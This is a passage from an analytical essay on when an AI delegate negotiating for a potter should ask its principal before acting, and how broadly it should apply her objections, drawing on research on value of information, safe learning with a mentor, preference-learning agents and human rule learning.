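L, the loss from crossing a side constraint, should be finite, even though Mara wouldn't agree to cross one for any sum. If L were infinite, the threshold would be zero, and the delegate would have to ask whenever there was any chance of a violation, which is nearly always. Anyone who delegates at all has to accept some small risk of a violation, even if she would never agree to a certain one.

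The delegate can also hold back without asking, which has a value of zero, so asking is better only if (1 − p)G is greater than c. Suppose pressing Tomas again would save Mara $15. The probability that she minds the pressure is 0.61, so asking is worth 0.39 × $15 − $2, or $3.85, while pressing him without asking would lose her $6.35 on average. But if the delegate is already 95% sure that it may not repeat a secret, asking would gain her at most $0.75 before subtracting the $2 cost of the question, so it should keep the secret without asking.

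This calculation covers a single deal, but one answer may settle many deals. If p is 0.9, a question about Tomas's next delivery is worth $1.50, which is less than it costs, but a question that settles the next ten deliveries is worth $15. Asking is also the safest way for the delegate to find out that it has been too careful, because it learns nothing by holding back.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a more general form of the rule to language-model agents. To value a question, the agent estimates how well its best action would turn out after each possible answer, averages these estimates, and subtracts how well its best action would turn out without asking. It asks the most valuable question if that value exceeds the burden of asking, and otherwise acts. Because the calculation includes the stakes, nobody has to set a confidence threshold for acting.

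Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty for asking a question was high. At the highest penalty in one series of tests, an agent that never asked scored 0 and one using the rule scored −0.96. The probabilities come from the language model itself, and they were less reliable for diseases than for animals. A delegate may be no better at estimating how likely Mara is to object.

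### Wrong answers and late ones

The table gives the ranges in which asking is the best of the three options if a question costs $2 and a permitted act gains Mara $15. Below each range the delegate should act, and above it the delegate should hold back.

| | Violation costs $20 | Violation costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Her answer is correct and in time | 0.10 to 0.87 | 0.002 to 0.87 |
| She wrongly approves one violation in ten | 0.11 to 0.76 | 0.002 to 0.11 |
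| The deal has an even chance of lapsing before she answers | 0.35 to 0.73 | 0.009 to 0.73 |

Wrong answers barely change the point at which the delegate should start asking, but they have much more effect on the point at which it should stop asking when the loss is large. If Mara approves one violation in ten by mistake, the delegate shouldn't ask about a $1,000 risk once its probability is above 0.11, because her approval wouldn't be reliable enough to act on. *CAPTURE* (2026), which deals with agents whose users change their preferences, similarly adds the error rate to the loss from asking. If a mistake is a loss of 1, a question is a loss of κ and the answer is wrong with probability ε, an agent that always asks has an expected loss of κ + ε. The proof does not establish how accurate real people's answers are.

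Even accurate answers help only if the delegate asks about the right things. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Questions to Decisions* with 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. The agent has incomplete records, and an operator knows the missing facts, including standing rules that nobody wrote down. In one task, the first vehicle's 10:00 return deadline changes the best route, while the second vehicle's 10:40 deadline sounds just as important but does not. A program calculated how much each fact mattered by comparing the best plans with and without it.

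Four leading language models discovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of those that didn't, so they were only slightly selective. Their first plans were unworkable in 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start. The operators answered only questions about a specific object, so an agent that asked "Any other constraints?" learned nothing. The experiment imposed that rule, but Mara would have trouble with such a question too, because she can't list limits she has never thought about. She could much more easily answer "May I tell Tomas that Ines is leaving?"

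An answer that comes late in a task can be nearly useless. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from the instructions for office, programming and other computer tasks, then supplied it at a chosen point. In one set of tasks, agents that never learned a missing goal had a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Learning it a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, but halfway through, only to 44%. When agents were nine-tenths of the way through before they learned which data to use, they did worse than agents that never learned it (25% against 33%).

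Missing rules are the closest match to Mara's unstated limits. In the programming tasks, agents succeeded 81% of the time when given the missing rule early, 68% when given it near the end, and 56% when never given it. Supplying the rule late probably still helped because a programmer can rewrite code that breaks it, but an agent can't undo a conversation with Tomas.

When the models in this study could choose when to ask, they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A delegate that asks about Ines halfway through the negotiation may already have mentioned her. Newer models may time their questions better.

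### Learning when a mistake is permanent

The delegate can use the threshold only if it has some idea of p, and it can't safely find p by trial and error. Mistake bounds assume that a learner can carry on after each error. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops this assumption and uses "catastrophe" for any harm that nobody can repair, which would include the disclosure to Tomas.

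In this model, an agent faces T cases in turn. In each case it can act on its own or ask a mentor, who shows it what she would do. Every act has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never sees that probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the agent's chance of getting through all T cases. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own, so regret is close to 1 if the mentor would have been safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

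Their first result is that regret approaches 1 in the worst case if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of cases. An agent must therefore keep asking at a steady rate or almost surely cause a catastrophe. This holds even if similar cases always call for similar acts.

The proof divides the possible cases into many small sections. In each section, one of two acts is safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in any other. Suppose there are a million cases in 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them, which amounts to about 450,000 wrong guesses. If each wrong guess has a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about one in 77,000.

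The second result is more hopeful. Suppose the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learner could master if mistakes were harmless, such as a class with finite Littlestone dimension, which any finite list of rules has. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero as T grows. The total risk over all T cases shrinks, not just the risk in each one.

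*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also do their job well. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two unknown actions, one leading to "Heaven" forever and the other to "Hell". Without help, no learner can tell them apart. Many earlier theories would judge an agent in Hell only by whether it made the best of being there. By that standard, a delegate that had driven Tomas away for good would be doing well if it bargained sensibly with whoever was left. The paper instead starts the mentor and the agent from the same place and compares where each ends up. The agent's average shortfall still approaches zero, and so does its rate of asking.

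### Acting in familiar cases

The 2025 algorithm runs an ordinary learner and adds a check for unfamiliar cases. Applied to Mara's delegate, it would work like this:

1. The learner proposes an act, such as pressing the supplier hard.
2. The delegate looks through the cases it asked about because they were unfamiliar, and picks out those in which Mara chose that same act.
3. If the most similar of these is close enough to the present case, the delegate goes ahead.
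4. Otherwise it asks Mara, does what she says, and stores the case with her answer.
5. It also asks at random now and then, even in familiar cases, so that the learner keeps improving.

The learner makes few mistakes, and the check limits the harm each one can do. The delegate acts on its own only when Mara has already chosen the same act in nearly the same circumstances. The circumstances must match more closely as the planned number of cases grows, so the total risk can shrink even though there are more chances to go wrong.

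The rate of asking falls very slowly when many features matter. If five numbers describe each deal, the bound on questions grows as T to the power 11/12, where T is the number of deals. Ignoring constants, the agent could ask about as many as 61% of 400 deals, and 32% of a million. Much of this asking comes from the agent's need to explore every kind of case by asking. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a stock of earlier examples could help a great deal.

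Mara's situation is easier than the model's in one way, because holding back is usually safe for her, whereas in the model neither act is known to be safe. A delegate that can always hold back safely can avoid a catastrophe without asking questions, but it still needs to ask them to avoid being too timid to be useful. Holding back may not be safe when there is a deadline, for example, because doing nothing may also cause permanent harm.

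In other ways the model assumes a lot about the mentor. She must be available whenever the delegate asks, follow a policy that never changes, and know what she would do in every case, including those she has never considered. The guarantee compares the delegate with the mentor, so the delegate becomes only about as safe as she is. If Mara would have let Ines's plans slip herself, a delegate that did the same would have no regret in the technical sense.

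The similarity assumption is harder still to satisfy. It requires that following Mara's answer from an earlier case add risk at most in proportion to the distance between the two cases. In the 2025 paper's example, two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, probably carry similar risks of cancer. But Mara's latest deal with Tomas may match last month's in supplier, clay and price, and differ only in that the delegate now knows something about Ines. If distance is measured by supplier, clay and price alone, the deal will count as familiar and the delegate will go ahead. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm must judge distances perfectly, and that reliably detecting unfamiliar cases is a major open problem.

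Their agent also learns only from the questions it asks. They leave for later the kind of lesson people learn by surviving a bad experience, such as becoming careful about food after being poisoned. The delegate learns from Mara's objections in this second way.

### Questions before, corrections afterwards

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) presents PAHF, a method developed at Meta and Princeton for agents to learn from both questions and objections. The agent keeps short written notes about each user's preferences. Before acting, it looks for a relevant note. If it finds none and the request is ambiguous, it asks the user and writes down the answer. If the user corrects it after it acts, a language model decides whether the correction contains a personal preference, and if so, the agent revises an old note or adds a new one.

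Liang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the agent's expected number of mistakes is O(K + γTm⁻ᵏ), where the O notation omits constant factors. T is the number of tasks, and K is the maximum number of times the user's preferences change. γ is the share of tasks that are ambiguous, meaning that even the best guess has at least some fixed chance of being wrong. The agent may ask up to k questions about each ambiguous task, and each question has m possible answers.

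The first term counts mistakes caused by changes. After each change, the agent acts on an outdated note once before the user corrects it. The second term counts mistakes on ambiguous tasks. Each answer divides the probability of choosing wrongly by at least m, so k answers divide it by at least mᵏ. Suppose Mara's delegate handles 400 deals, a quarter of them ambiguous, and her preferences change three times. Ignoring constants, the bound is 103 mistakes if the delegate asks no questions. Asking one four-way question per ambiguous deal reduces it to 28, and asking two reduces it to about nine.

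Asking questions about ambiguous tasks cannot replace corrections, however many questions the agent asks. To show this, Liang and colleagues consider an agent whose notes make every task look clear. Its user's preferences change once, at a random moment, and nothing in the tasks reveals the change. If the agent ignores corrections, it gets at least about a quarter of its tasks wrong on average, or 100 in 400 deals, whatever its strategy.

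The bound counts every mistake equally, regardless of harm, so fetching the wrong drink is weighted the same as revealing Ines's plans. An agent that makes one mistake after each change in preferences might be excellent at fetching drinks but unacceptable with secrets. When secrets are involved, Mara would need the delegate to ask before acting on an old note, even if the note seemed clear.

The proof also assumes that answers are always true and that a correction reveals the right act. An objection like "I wish you hadn't done that to Tomas" doesn't reveal the right act. In Tang and colleagues' study, 19 people acted as operators in 79 sessions, and 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. A standard simulated user left it out 7% of the time. Experiments with simulated users may therefore make corrections look more informative than people's corrections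 really are.

### What happened when preferences changed

PAHF's experiments used simulated users. In the shopping test, each of 20 users had 45 tasks per phase, over four phases. The agent chose one of three products or bought nothing, and a product was acceptable only if every listed feature suited the user. Many of the wrong products had attractive features and a single unacceptable one. The agent could ask only one question per task, which a language model answered as the user. After a wrong choice, a fixed program named the wrong feature.

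Liang and colleagues let the agents learn the users' preferences, then tested the agents without feedback. Next they reshuffled every user's preferences, let the agents learn again, and retested them. A similar experiment with household tasks had 40 simulated users. The table shows the percentage of test tasks the agents got right.

| | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after | Household, before | Household, after |
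|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 27.8 | 27.0 | 32.3 | 44.8 |
| Questions only | 34.4 | 56.0 | 54.1 | 35.7 |
| Later feedback only | 38.9 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| Both | 41.3 | 70.3 | 70.5 | 68.8 |

The shopping agents with memory did better after the change than before it. The agent without memory scored about the same on both tests, so the second test was probably no easier. The agents with memory had been through another round of learning by then, which may explain their improvement.

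The household test shows most clearly what goes wrong when an agent asks questions before acting but doesn't learn from feedback afterwards. The agent's success rate fell from 54.1% to 35.7%, below that of an agent with no memory. In one example, a user called Avery tells the agent that her favourite drink is herbal tea, and later switches to coffee. When she then asks for her favourite drink, the agent finds its note about tea and brings tea again. It doesn't ask first because it asks only when it is unsure, and the outdated note makes the request seem clear. An agent that also learned from feedback would make this mistake only once.

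Letting agents ask questions before acting, as well as get feedback afterward, improved their final scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. In a repeat of the shopping test with a different language model as the agent, the improvement after the change was 0.8 points. But these scores leave out the mistakes agents made while learning. Those mistakes are the ones that matter to Tomas and Ines, and preventing early ones is the main purpose of asking. Agents that could ask did much better on their first attempts.

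These agents also had more help than Mara's delegate can expect. The program flagged every wrong choice, whether the agent bought the wrong product or bought nothing when one of the products was suitable. Mara can't be relied on to notice either kind of mistake.

The asking rule has the same weakness as an agent that only asks. If the delegate treats an old answer as certain, p is zero and no loss is large enough to justify a question. Its confidence in an answer should therefore decline with time. Suppose Mara permitted something, and each month there is a 1% chance that she comes to object to it. The probability that she now objects passes 0.10, the threshold for a $20 loss, after 11 months, so the delegate should check about once a year. For a $1,000 loss the threshold is 0.002, which the probability passes in about six days, so in practice the delegate should ask every time.

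### The cost of interruption

Two dollars is only a placeholder for how much a question burdens Mara. Gulati and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the effect of an interruption depended on when it came, and that people took time to recover from badly timed ones. A question disrupts Mara more while she is shaping a bowl than while she is having coffee. Unless an offer is about to expire, the delegate could save its questions and send several together.

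Each question probably also burdens Mara more than the one before. Dong and colleagues give every question the same penalty, which they describe as a simplification. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) instead lets users set a word budget for each message. Messages within the budget carry no penalty, and beyond it the penalty grows steadily with length. Neither scheme accounts for the possibility that Mara starts approving things without reading them, which may be the worst effect of too many questions.

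If the principal carelessly said "yes" half the time, asking would prevent only half of the violations it should, and both asking thresholds would double. The delegate might also store a careless "yes" as permission and rely on it for months. Because her attention is limited, the delegate may do better to prioritize the questions with the highest expected loss. A question about a secret would then come before ten questions about delivery charges.

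### Going part of the way

Asking first matters less when Mara can easily correct the delegate afterwards. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent, REVOIR, therefore compares the value of asking now with the value of acting and perhaps being corrected. They tested it and other methods on ambiguous questions. In one version of the test, the agent's first answer was final, and in the other, a simulated user could correct it. REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when corrections were possible, while every other method needed more.

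A delay in correcting a wrong trivia answer does no harm, but Mara can reduce the loss from an unwanted purchase only if she notices it in time. Suppose an unwanted order of clay would cost her $20, or $5 if she returns it. If she reads every report and objects to 80% of unwanted orders in time to return them, the average loss is 0.8 × $5 + 0.2 × $20, or $8, and the asking threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.25. If she reads only one report in ten, the average loss is $18.80 and the threshold barely rises.

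The delegate can also make a deal easier to undo by agreeing on a price with Tomas that isn't final until Mara approves it. Mara would then see a real offer before it took effect, and she may find it easier to tell what she minds about a real offer than about an imaginary one. But Tomas has to negotiate without knowing whether he has a sale, and if Mara often says no, he may stop giving the delegate his best price.

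When Mara can't approve a deal in time, the delegate might pay for a right to cancel. The right is worth buying if the fee is less than the probability that she will object in time, multiplied by what cancelling would save her. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she would reject a contract, an 80% chance that she would notice in time if so, and a saving of $40 from cancelling. The right to cancel is then worth $3.20. If she were free to answer, asking her would be cheaper, at a cost of $2.

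Provisional offers and cancellation rights protect Mara only from bad terms. By the time she sees the draft agreement, the delegate may already have bullied Tomas or told him about Ines, and rejecting the agreement won't undo that. The delegate needs her approval before it says such things, for instance by showing her the message it wants to send.

The delegate can often put off that question by taking the reversible steps first. It might ask Tomas for his price list, then ask politely for a discount, and write to Mara only if he refuses. If he agrees, it doesn't have to find out how she feels about pressing him harder.

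## How far one objection should apply

Eventually the delegate will negotiate with somebody other than Tomas. It will then have to decide the scope of the limit it has learned, meaning the acts, counterparts and situations the limit applies to. Mara's message mentioned only one man and one deal, so the delegate has to work out nearly all of this itself.

The lesson might extend to other counterparts, such as the woman who sells Mara her glazes, or to other acts. If Mara dislikes threats, she may dislike invented deadlines too. The stakes may also matter, since pressing Tomas over a delivery charge is very different from pressing him over half his income. The relevant stakes are what Tomas could lose, not what Mara could gain, because a side constraint applies however large the discount.

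A principal's relationship to the same person can change. If Tomas bids against Mara for a used kiln, she may feel that friends can compete as hard as they like at an auction. Limits can also end. Once Ines has told Tomas her plans herself, the delegate no longer breaks a confidence by mentioning them to him. If Mara and Tomas fall out, she may stop caring how the delegate bargains with him.

A new case usually differs in several of these ways at once. A wholesaler isn't Tomas, isn't Mara's friend, and can probably better afford a bad deal. If Mara doesn't mind the delegate pressing the wholesaler, that still won't show which of those differences made the pressure acceptable.

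### Four new cases

To predict whether a new act would cross a limit, the delegate can add up the probabilities of all the explanations under which the act is forbidden. After Mara's bare complaint, the probabilities were 0.27 for a limit that protects only Tomas, 0.27 for one that protects all the small suppliers she knows, 0.07 for one that protects everybody, and 0.34 for a limit on passing on confidences. The thresholds for asking were 0.10 for a $20 violation and 0.002 for a $1,000 one.

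| New act | Limits that forbid it | Probability of a violation | Violation costs $20 | Violation costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing Tomas hard, with no secrets | Tomas, small suppliers, everybody | 0.61 | Ask | Ask |
| Pressing another small supplier Mara knows | Small suppliers, everybody | 0.34 | Ask | Ask |
| Pressing a wholesaler she has never met | Everybody | 0.07 | Go ahead | Ask |
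| Politely passing a confidence to the wholesaler | Confidences | 0.34 | Ask | Ask |

The delegate may act without asking only with the wholesaler, and only if Mara could repair the damage cheaply. The $20 column is unrealistic for the secret, because nobody can take back a secret once it is shared. If Mara wrongly approves one violation in ten, a 0.34 probability of violation is too high to make asking about a single $1,000 risk worthwhile, so the delegate should keep the secret without asking.

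These predictions assume that only one explanation is true. If Mara can have a limit on pressure and another on confidences, the four probabilities rise slightly, to 0.70, 0.39, 0.08 and 0.39, and the delegate makes the same decisions.

The prior probabilities matter more, because Mara's complaint left the odds among the four limits unchanged. Nobody has measured the priors for the limit that protects everybody or the one that protects only Tomas. If the delegate had set the first at 0.10 instead of 0.05 and lowered the second by the same amount, the probability for the wholesaler would be 0.14, and the delegate would have to ask.

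The five explanations also leave out stakes and time, so the delegate would calculate the same 0.61 for pressing Tomas over $15 next week as for pressing him over $1,500 in ten years.

### Why several examples can narrow a rule

Suppose Mara gives the delegate examples of suppliers it mustn't press. She buys from 15 suppliers and knows 10 of them, including Tomas, whom she names first. Assume she picked him at random from the suppliers her limit protects. The chance of her naming him was 1 in 10 if the limit protects only the suppliers she knows, and 1 in 15 if it protects all of them. This one example therefore favours the narrower rule by only 1.5 to 1.

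If she gives five examples and knows all five people, the ratio is 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1 (12 to 1 if she never repeats a name). If her limit protected strangers too, it would be an odd coincidence for her to name only people she knows. In general, under a rule that covers k cases, each randomly chosen example has a probability of 1/k and n examples have a probability of 1/kⁿ, so the advantage of a small rule grows exponentially with the number of examples.

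Psychologists call this the size principle. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue that it helps explain how people learn moral rules as well as the meanings of words.

More varied examples support a wider rule. Suppose Mara says pressure would be wrong in three deals, worth $40, $45 and $50. A rule covering exactly that range spans $10, and a rule extending $10 further at each end spans $30, so the three examples favour the narrower rule by 3³, or 27 to 1. If the deals are worth $20, $50 and $80, the same extension widens the range only from $60 to $80, so the ratio is about 2.4 to 1.

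However, Mara was reacting to the delegate's choice to press Tomas, not choosing him as an example. When the learner supplies the cases, an objection to an act is equally likely under every limit that forbids it, so the size principle doesn't apply. If the delegate has pressed only suppliers Mara knows, five objections would all concern people she knows, and that is no evidence that she would let it press strangers.

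Her silence about other people can narrow the rule instead. Suppose the delegate also presses three strangers, and Mara reads every transcript without objecting. With the same chances as before, each silence has a probability of 0.9 if her limit protects only people she knows and 0.2 if it protects everybody. The three silences favour the narrower limit by 4.5³, or about 91 to 1. If she reads only one transcript in ten, they favour it by about 1.25 to 1.

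### How people read a prohibition

Mara writes to the delegate much as she would to a person, so she probably expects it to understand her as a person would. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested how far people extend a rule when they have seen only a few violations. They showed 480 adults an island of about 100 cartoon inhabitants, who in most versions belonged to two groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video picked out four ribbon wearers from one group and labelled each "This is against the rule." Participants then judged whether other individuals, including a purple, spiky visitor called a Zorg, were breaking the rule. They then repeated the task with hats instead of ribbons.

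The researchers varied the sampled group's share of the population. The table shows how often participants applied the rule to a new individual wearing the same item.

| Sampled group's share of the island | Same group | Other group | Visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 28% | 42% |
| 50% | 87% | 39% | 48% |
| 80% | 92% | 48% | 53% |
| 100% | 83% | 71% | 72% |

(On the island with a single group, the "other group" was also new to the participants.)

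People applied the rule more narrowly when the violations came from a minority, as the size principle predicts. If the rule covers everyone, four violators are much less likely to all come from a group that makes up a fifth of the island than from one that makes up most of it. But people narrowed the rule far less than the principle implies. If a rule for the sampled group alone and a rule for everyone start out equally likely, four random violations from a 20% minority favour the narrow rule by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. Yet participants applied the rule only to the sampled group in just 54% of the trials that the researchers could classify. Partington and colleagues also compared people with a Bayesian model that had no initial preference, and concluded that people lean towards inclusive rules.

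When the violators came from a minority, people were more willing to apply the rule to the visitor, an outsider, than to islanders in the other group. Perhaps this is because they had seen many of that group wear ribbons without anyone complaining, while nobody had yet had a chance to complain about the visitor. A supplier the delegate has never dealt with is like the visitor, and one it has pressed with Mara's full knowledge is like the islanders in that group.

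In a second study, with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds also adjusted the rule's scope to the size of the group, but five- and six-year-olds applied it widely whichever group the violators came from.

The experiments differ importantly from Mara's case because the question about the islanders' rule is who has to obey it, while the question about hers is whom it protects. People may extend a duty to wear no ribbons more or less readily than they extend protection from a hard bargain. The task was also much clearer than Mara's message, because participants knew that there was a rule and which individuals had broken it.

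### Causing harm and allowing it

How far an objection applies also depends on what the delegate has to do to violate the limit. If Tomas guesses that Ines is leaving and the delegate says nothing to dissuade him, for example, it has let him find out without telling him.

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, describe an earlier finding by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues. People who saw a single violation, in which someone deliberately caused an outcome, inferred that the rule forbade causing the outcome but not allowing it. If Mara's delegate interpreted her objection the same way, it could let Tomas go on guessing.

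Ayars and Nichols suspected that people expect rules to work this way because most of the rules they have met do. In one study, participants learned either three rules against causing an outcome or three against allowing one. The second group was more likely to think a new rule also forbade allowing its outcome. In another, participants expected this more strongly after learning three such rules than after learning one. In a third, reading about laws that punish even accidents made people more likely to think a new rule covered accidents. The learners were forming an overhypothesis, a belief about what rules of a certain type are usually like.

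One objection gives a delegate little evidence of its own scope, but the scope of Mara's earlier limits can help the delegate interpret it. From those limits the delegate could learn an overhypothesis, a general belief about how far her limits tend to extend. Suppose her last three limits on dealing with Tomas all turned out to protect every small supplier she knows. If the delegate began with no idea how often her limits extend that far, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 4 in 5 chance of doing so. When the delegate uses those odds instead of even ones, the probability that it is not allowed to press another small supplier rises from 0.34 to 0.50.

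### What people assume about everything else

Nobody can list every act they forbid, so anyone who learns a rule must assume something about the acts it leaves out. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, tested what people assume. They described a farm with four coloured barns and a rule book for mice that "has only two rules". Forty adults read that mice must not visit the red barn or the yellow barn, and another 40 read that mice were allowed to visit those two. Everyone then rated whether a mouse could visit the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible).

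The average rating was 5.74 after the two prohibitions and 1.93 after the two permissions. People who read prohibitions assumed everything else was allowed, while those who read permissions assumed everything else was forbidden. Gaus and Nichols (2017) had already reported the same pattern in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*.

An objection is a prohibition, so someone reading Mara's message this way would make the serious mistake of concluding that the delegate may do anything she hasn't complained about. Stegall and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's assumption that a teacher knows all the rules and teaches the most informative ones. The rule book also left no room for a third rule. But Mara was reacting to one deal, not teaching a complete set of rules. If she has never thought about invented deadlines, she can't have left them out on purpose.

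However, *Unspoken Rules* (Nichols and Gaus, 2018) found that learners were less inclined to treat an unmentioned act as permitted if it could do harm. A delegate could sensibly make the same exception. It could treat Mara's silence about paper colours as permission to choose one, but not treat her silence about rumours as permission to spread them.

Some corrections are obligations instead of prohibitions, such as "Always offer Tomas his usual price." Stegall and colleagues told 40 more adults that mice must visit two barns. Their average rating for whether a mouse was permitted to visit the green barn was 4.02, not significantly above the midpoint of 3.5, although they tended to say that the visit wasn't forbidden. Children aged four to six drew the opposite conclusion about new cases from obligations. A delegate therefore shouldn't infer much from what Mara leaves out of such a correction.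 For example, being told to offer Tomas his usual price doesn't entitle the delegate to be rude to him about delivery.

### Asking about a whole type of case

The delegate could ask Mara how far her limit extends. Bessiere and others devised generalization queries for this purpose in constraint acquisition, where a program learns the rules of a problem from a user's answers. Once the program has learned a rule for one case, it asks whether the rule holds for every case of that type. For example, after learning that two cells in a Sudoku row must differ, it can ask whether any two cells in any row must differ. A single yes replaces many questions about individual pairs.

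Mara's delegate might ask, "Would you mind my pressing the other small suppliers you know?" The group it asks about first affects how many questions it needs. Suppose it knows that she minds the pressure but not whom she wants to protect, and the probabilities are 0.44 for Tomas alone, 0.44 for the small suppliers she knows and 0.11 for everybody. If it asks about the small suppliers first, a no settles the matter and a yes leaves one more question about strangers, for an average of 1.56 questions. Starting with "Should I never press anybody?" takes an average of 1.89, because the answer is probably no and the delegate then has to ask about the small suppliers.

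Tsouros and Stergiou point out that generalization queries reduce the number of questions but require more expertise from the user. Mara would have to think about ten people at once. She might say yes while picturing the two who are struggling, and forget the clay merchant, who enjoys haggling and would be insulted by an easy customer. Adding "Does that include the clay merchant?" would make the question a little longer, but it would help because Mara would have to consider the most doubtful case as well as the category.

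### Shrinking a rule that is too broad

A rule that is too broad may still be partly right. Balafas and colleagues designed their method for this situation. Their program looks for patterns in a few solutions the user has accepted, and some of these patterns hold only by accident. In one example, it produces a rule that five quantities may add up to no more than 20, when the real limit covers only four of them.

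To test a candidate rule, the program proposes a solution that violates that rule and satisfies all the others. For example, the four quantities that matter might add up to 18, and the fifth might be 5. The total of 23 exceeds the five-quantity rule's limit of 20, but the user accepts the solution, so the rule must be wrong. The program then tries up to three narrower versions with the same form and limit, each leaving out one quantity from the beginning, middle or end of the list. It tests each version in the same way. If a narrower version also fails, the program can narrow it again, down to a set depth.

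Balafas and colleagues tested the method on five problems, starting from five accepted solutions each. In a problem about scheduling nurses, the rules it learned allowed every valid schedule in a sample of 100. When the program discarded faulty rules instead of shrinking them, the final rules allowed only 58% of valid schedules, and only 52% of valid solutions to a problem about allocating computing resources. Balafas and colleagues attribute this excess strictness to the program settling too early on a set that still contained faulty rules, because it had no narrower versions to explore.

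The delegate could narrow "Never press a supplier hard" in much the same way. It would ask Mara whether it could press the wholesaler hard while staying polite and revealing nothing confidential, so that her answer would concern only this limit. If she approved, it would exempt wholesalers from the rule and keep applying it to all other suppliers. The test would harm no one, because she would be judging a proposal.

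The delegate can't simply use this method from that point on, though. Refining the rules took more than a hundred questions on each problem, far more than Mara would answer. One acceptance also removes a rule for good, so a careless yes could delete a limit she wants to keep. And the program starts with solutions the user has accepted, while the delegate starts with an act Mara has rejected and must guess how broad its first rule should be.

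### A broad reading for the time being

The delegate could start by reading the objection broadly until Mara says otherwise. After her complaint about Tomas, it would stop pressing any small supplier she knows. The main advantage is that other people wouldn't suffer the same treatment before the delegate learned that Mara minds it. An apology to Tomas would mean little if the delegate did the same thing to the glaze seller a week later, and Mara would have reason to be angrier the second time.

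But one-sided feedback can easily make a temporary rule permanent. Worse, the delegate might take Mara's lack of objections as confirmation that the rule is right, even though she would also have no objections if the rule were needlessly strict.

An expiry date is a seriously flawed remedy. Suppose the delegate expects 20 more deals with small suppliers Mara knows. Pressing hard would gain her $15 per deal if she permits it, and there is a 0.34 probability that she does not. Suppose also that she notices and objects to the first violation, that the delegate then stops, and that asking her a question costs her $2 and gets a correct answer.

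| Policy | Average violations | Value if a violation costs $100 | Value if it costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never press them | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Press from the first deal | 0.34 | $164 | −$141 |
| Hold back for five deals, then press | 0.34 | $115 | −$190 |
| Hold back for five deals, then ask | 0 | $147 | $147 |
| Ask before the first deal | 0 | $196 | $196 |

Holding back for five deals and then pressing is worse than pressing from the start, however bad a violation would be. The delegate learns nothing while it holds back, so it gives up the gains from five deals and then takes exactly the same risk as before when the rule expires. The risk is much greater if Mara reads only one transcript in ten. If she does have a limit, and each violation has an 8% chance of drawing an objection, the delegate would commit about nine violations on average in the remaining 15 deals.

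The table also shows that, over 20 deals, never pressing these suppliers is better than pressing from the start only if a violation costs more than about $585. The suppliers might disagree with that figure, because it includes their feelings only to the extent that Mara cares about them.

An expiry date makes more sense if the limit may lapse. Mara might, for example, want the delegate to be lenient with small suppliers only during a bad winter. But unless she gives a date, the delegate would have to wait a long time. If a limit has a 5% chance of lapsing each month, the probability that she still objects takes about two years to fall from 0.34 to the $20 threshold of 0.10, and more than eight years to reach the $1,000 threshold of 0.002. For a secret, the delegate should instead wait for an event, such as Ines announcing her plans.

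A scheduled question does much better because the delegate learns something before it acts. Even if Mara wrongly approves one violation in ten and a violation costs $1,000, asking before the first of the 20 deals is worth $162. Each deal the delegate makes before asking costs her about $10, so the best time to ask is usually just before the next deal the answer applies to. A fixed date could come long after that deal, or prompt a question about a type of supplier that Mara no longer uses. It may still be worth waiting a few days if she is upset, since she might forbid more in anger than she wants to.

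If Mara doesn't answer, the delegate has to choose between pressing and holding back. For a single deal worth $15, holding back is better if the probability of a violation is above 15/(15 + L), where L is what the violation would cost her in dollars. That threshold is 0.43 for a $20 violation, 0.13 for a $100 one and 0.015 for a $1,000 one. The delegate should therefore hold back from pressing another small supplier if a violation would cost Mara $100, but not if it would cost her only $20.

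The delegate can read some parts of the objection more broadly than others. Extending the limit on pressure to every supplier could cost Mara money in most of her deals, so the delegate should ask her about it soon. She would lose very little if the limit on confidences were extended to every counterpart, because she rarely gains from having a secret told, and she may be content to keep that rule for good.

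## Whether language models apply corrections where they belong

Mara's delegate may choose a sensible scope for her objection and still apply the objection in the wrong places. Suppose it keeps a note that it must not press the small suppliers she knows. If the delegate runs on a language model, it probably rereads that note before every negotiation, including those with wholesalers, and must decide each time whether the note applies. Over-application means following a learned rule or stored preference where it doesn't apply. Researchers have measured it mostly with people's tastes and writing styles, and have found a lot of it.

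### Feedback that spreads to other tasks

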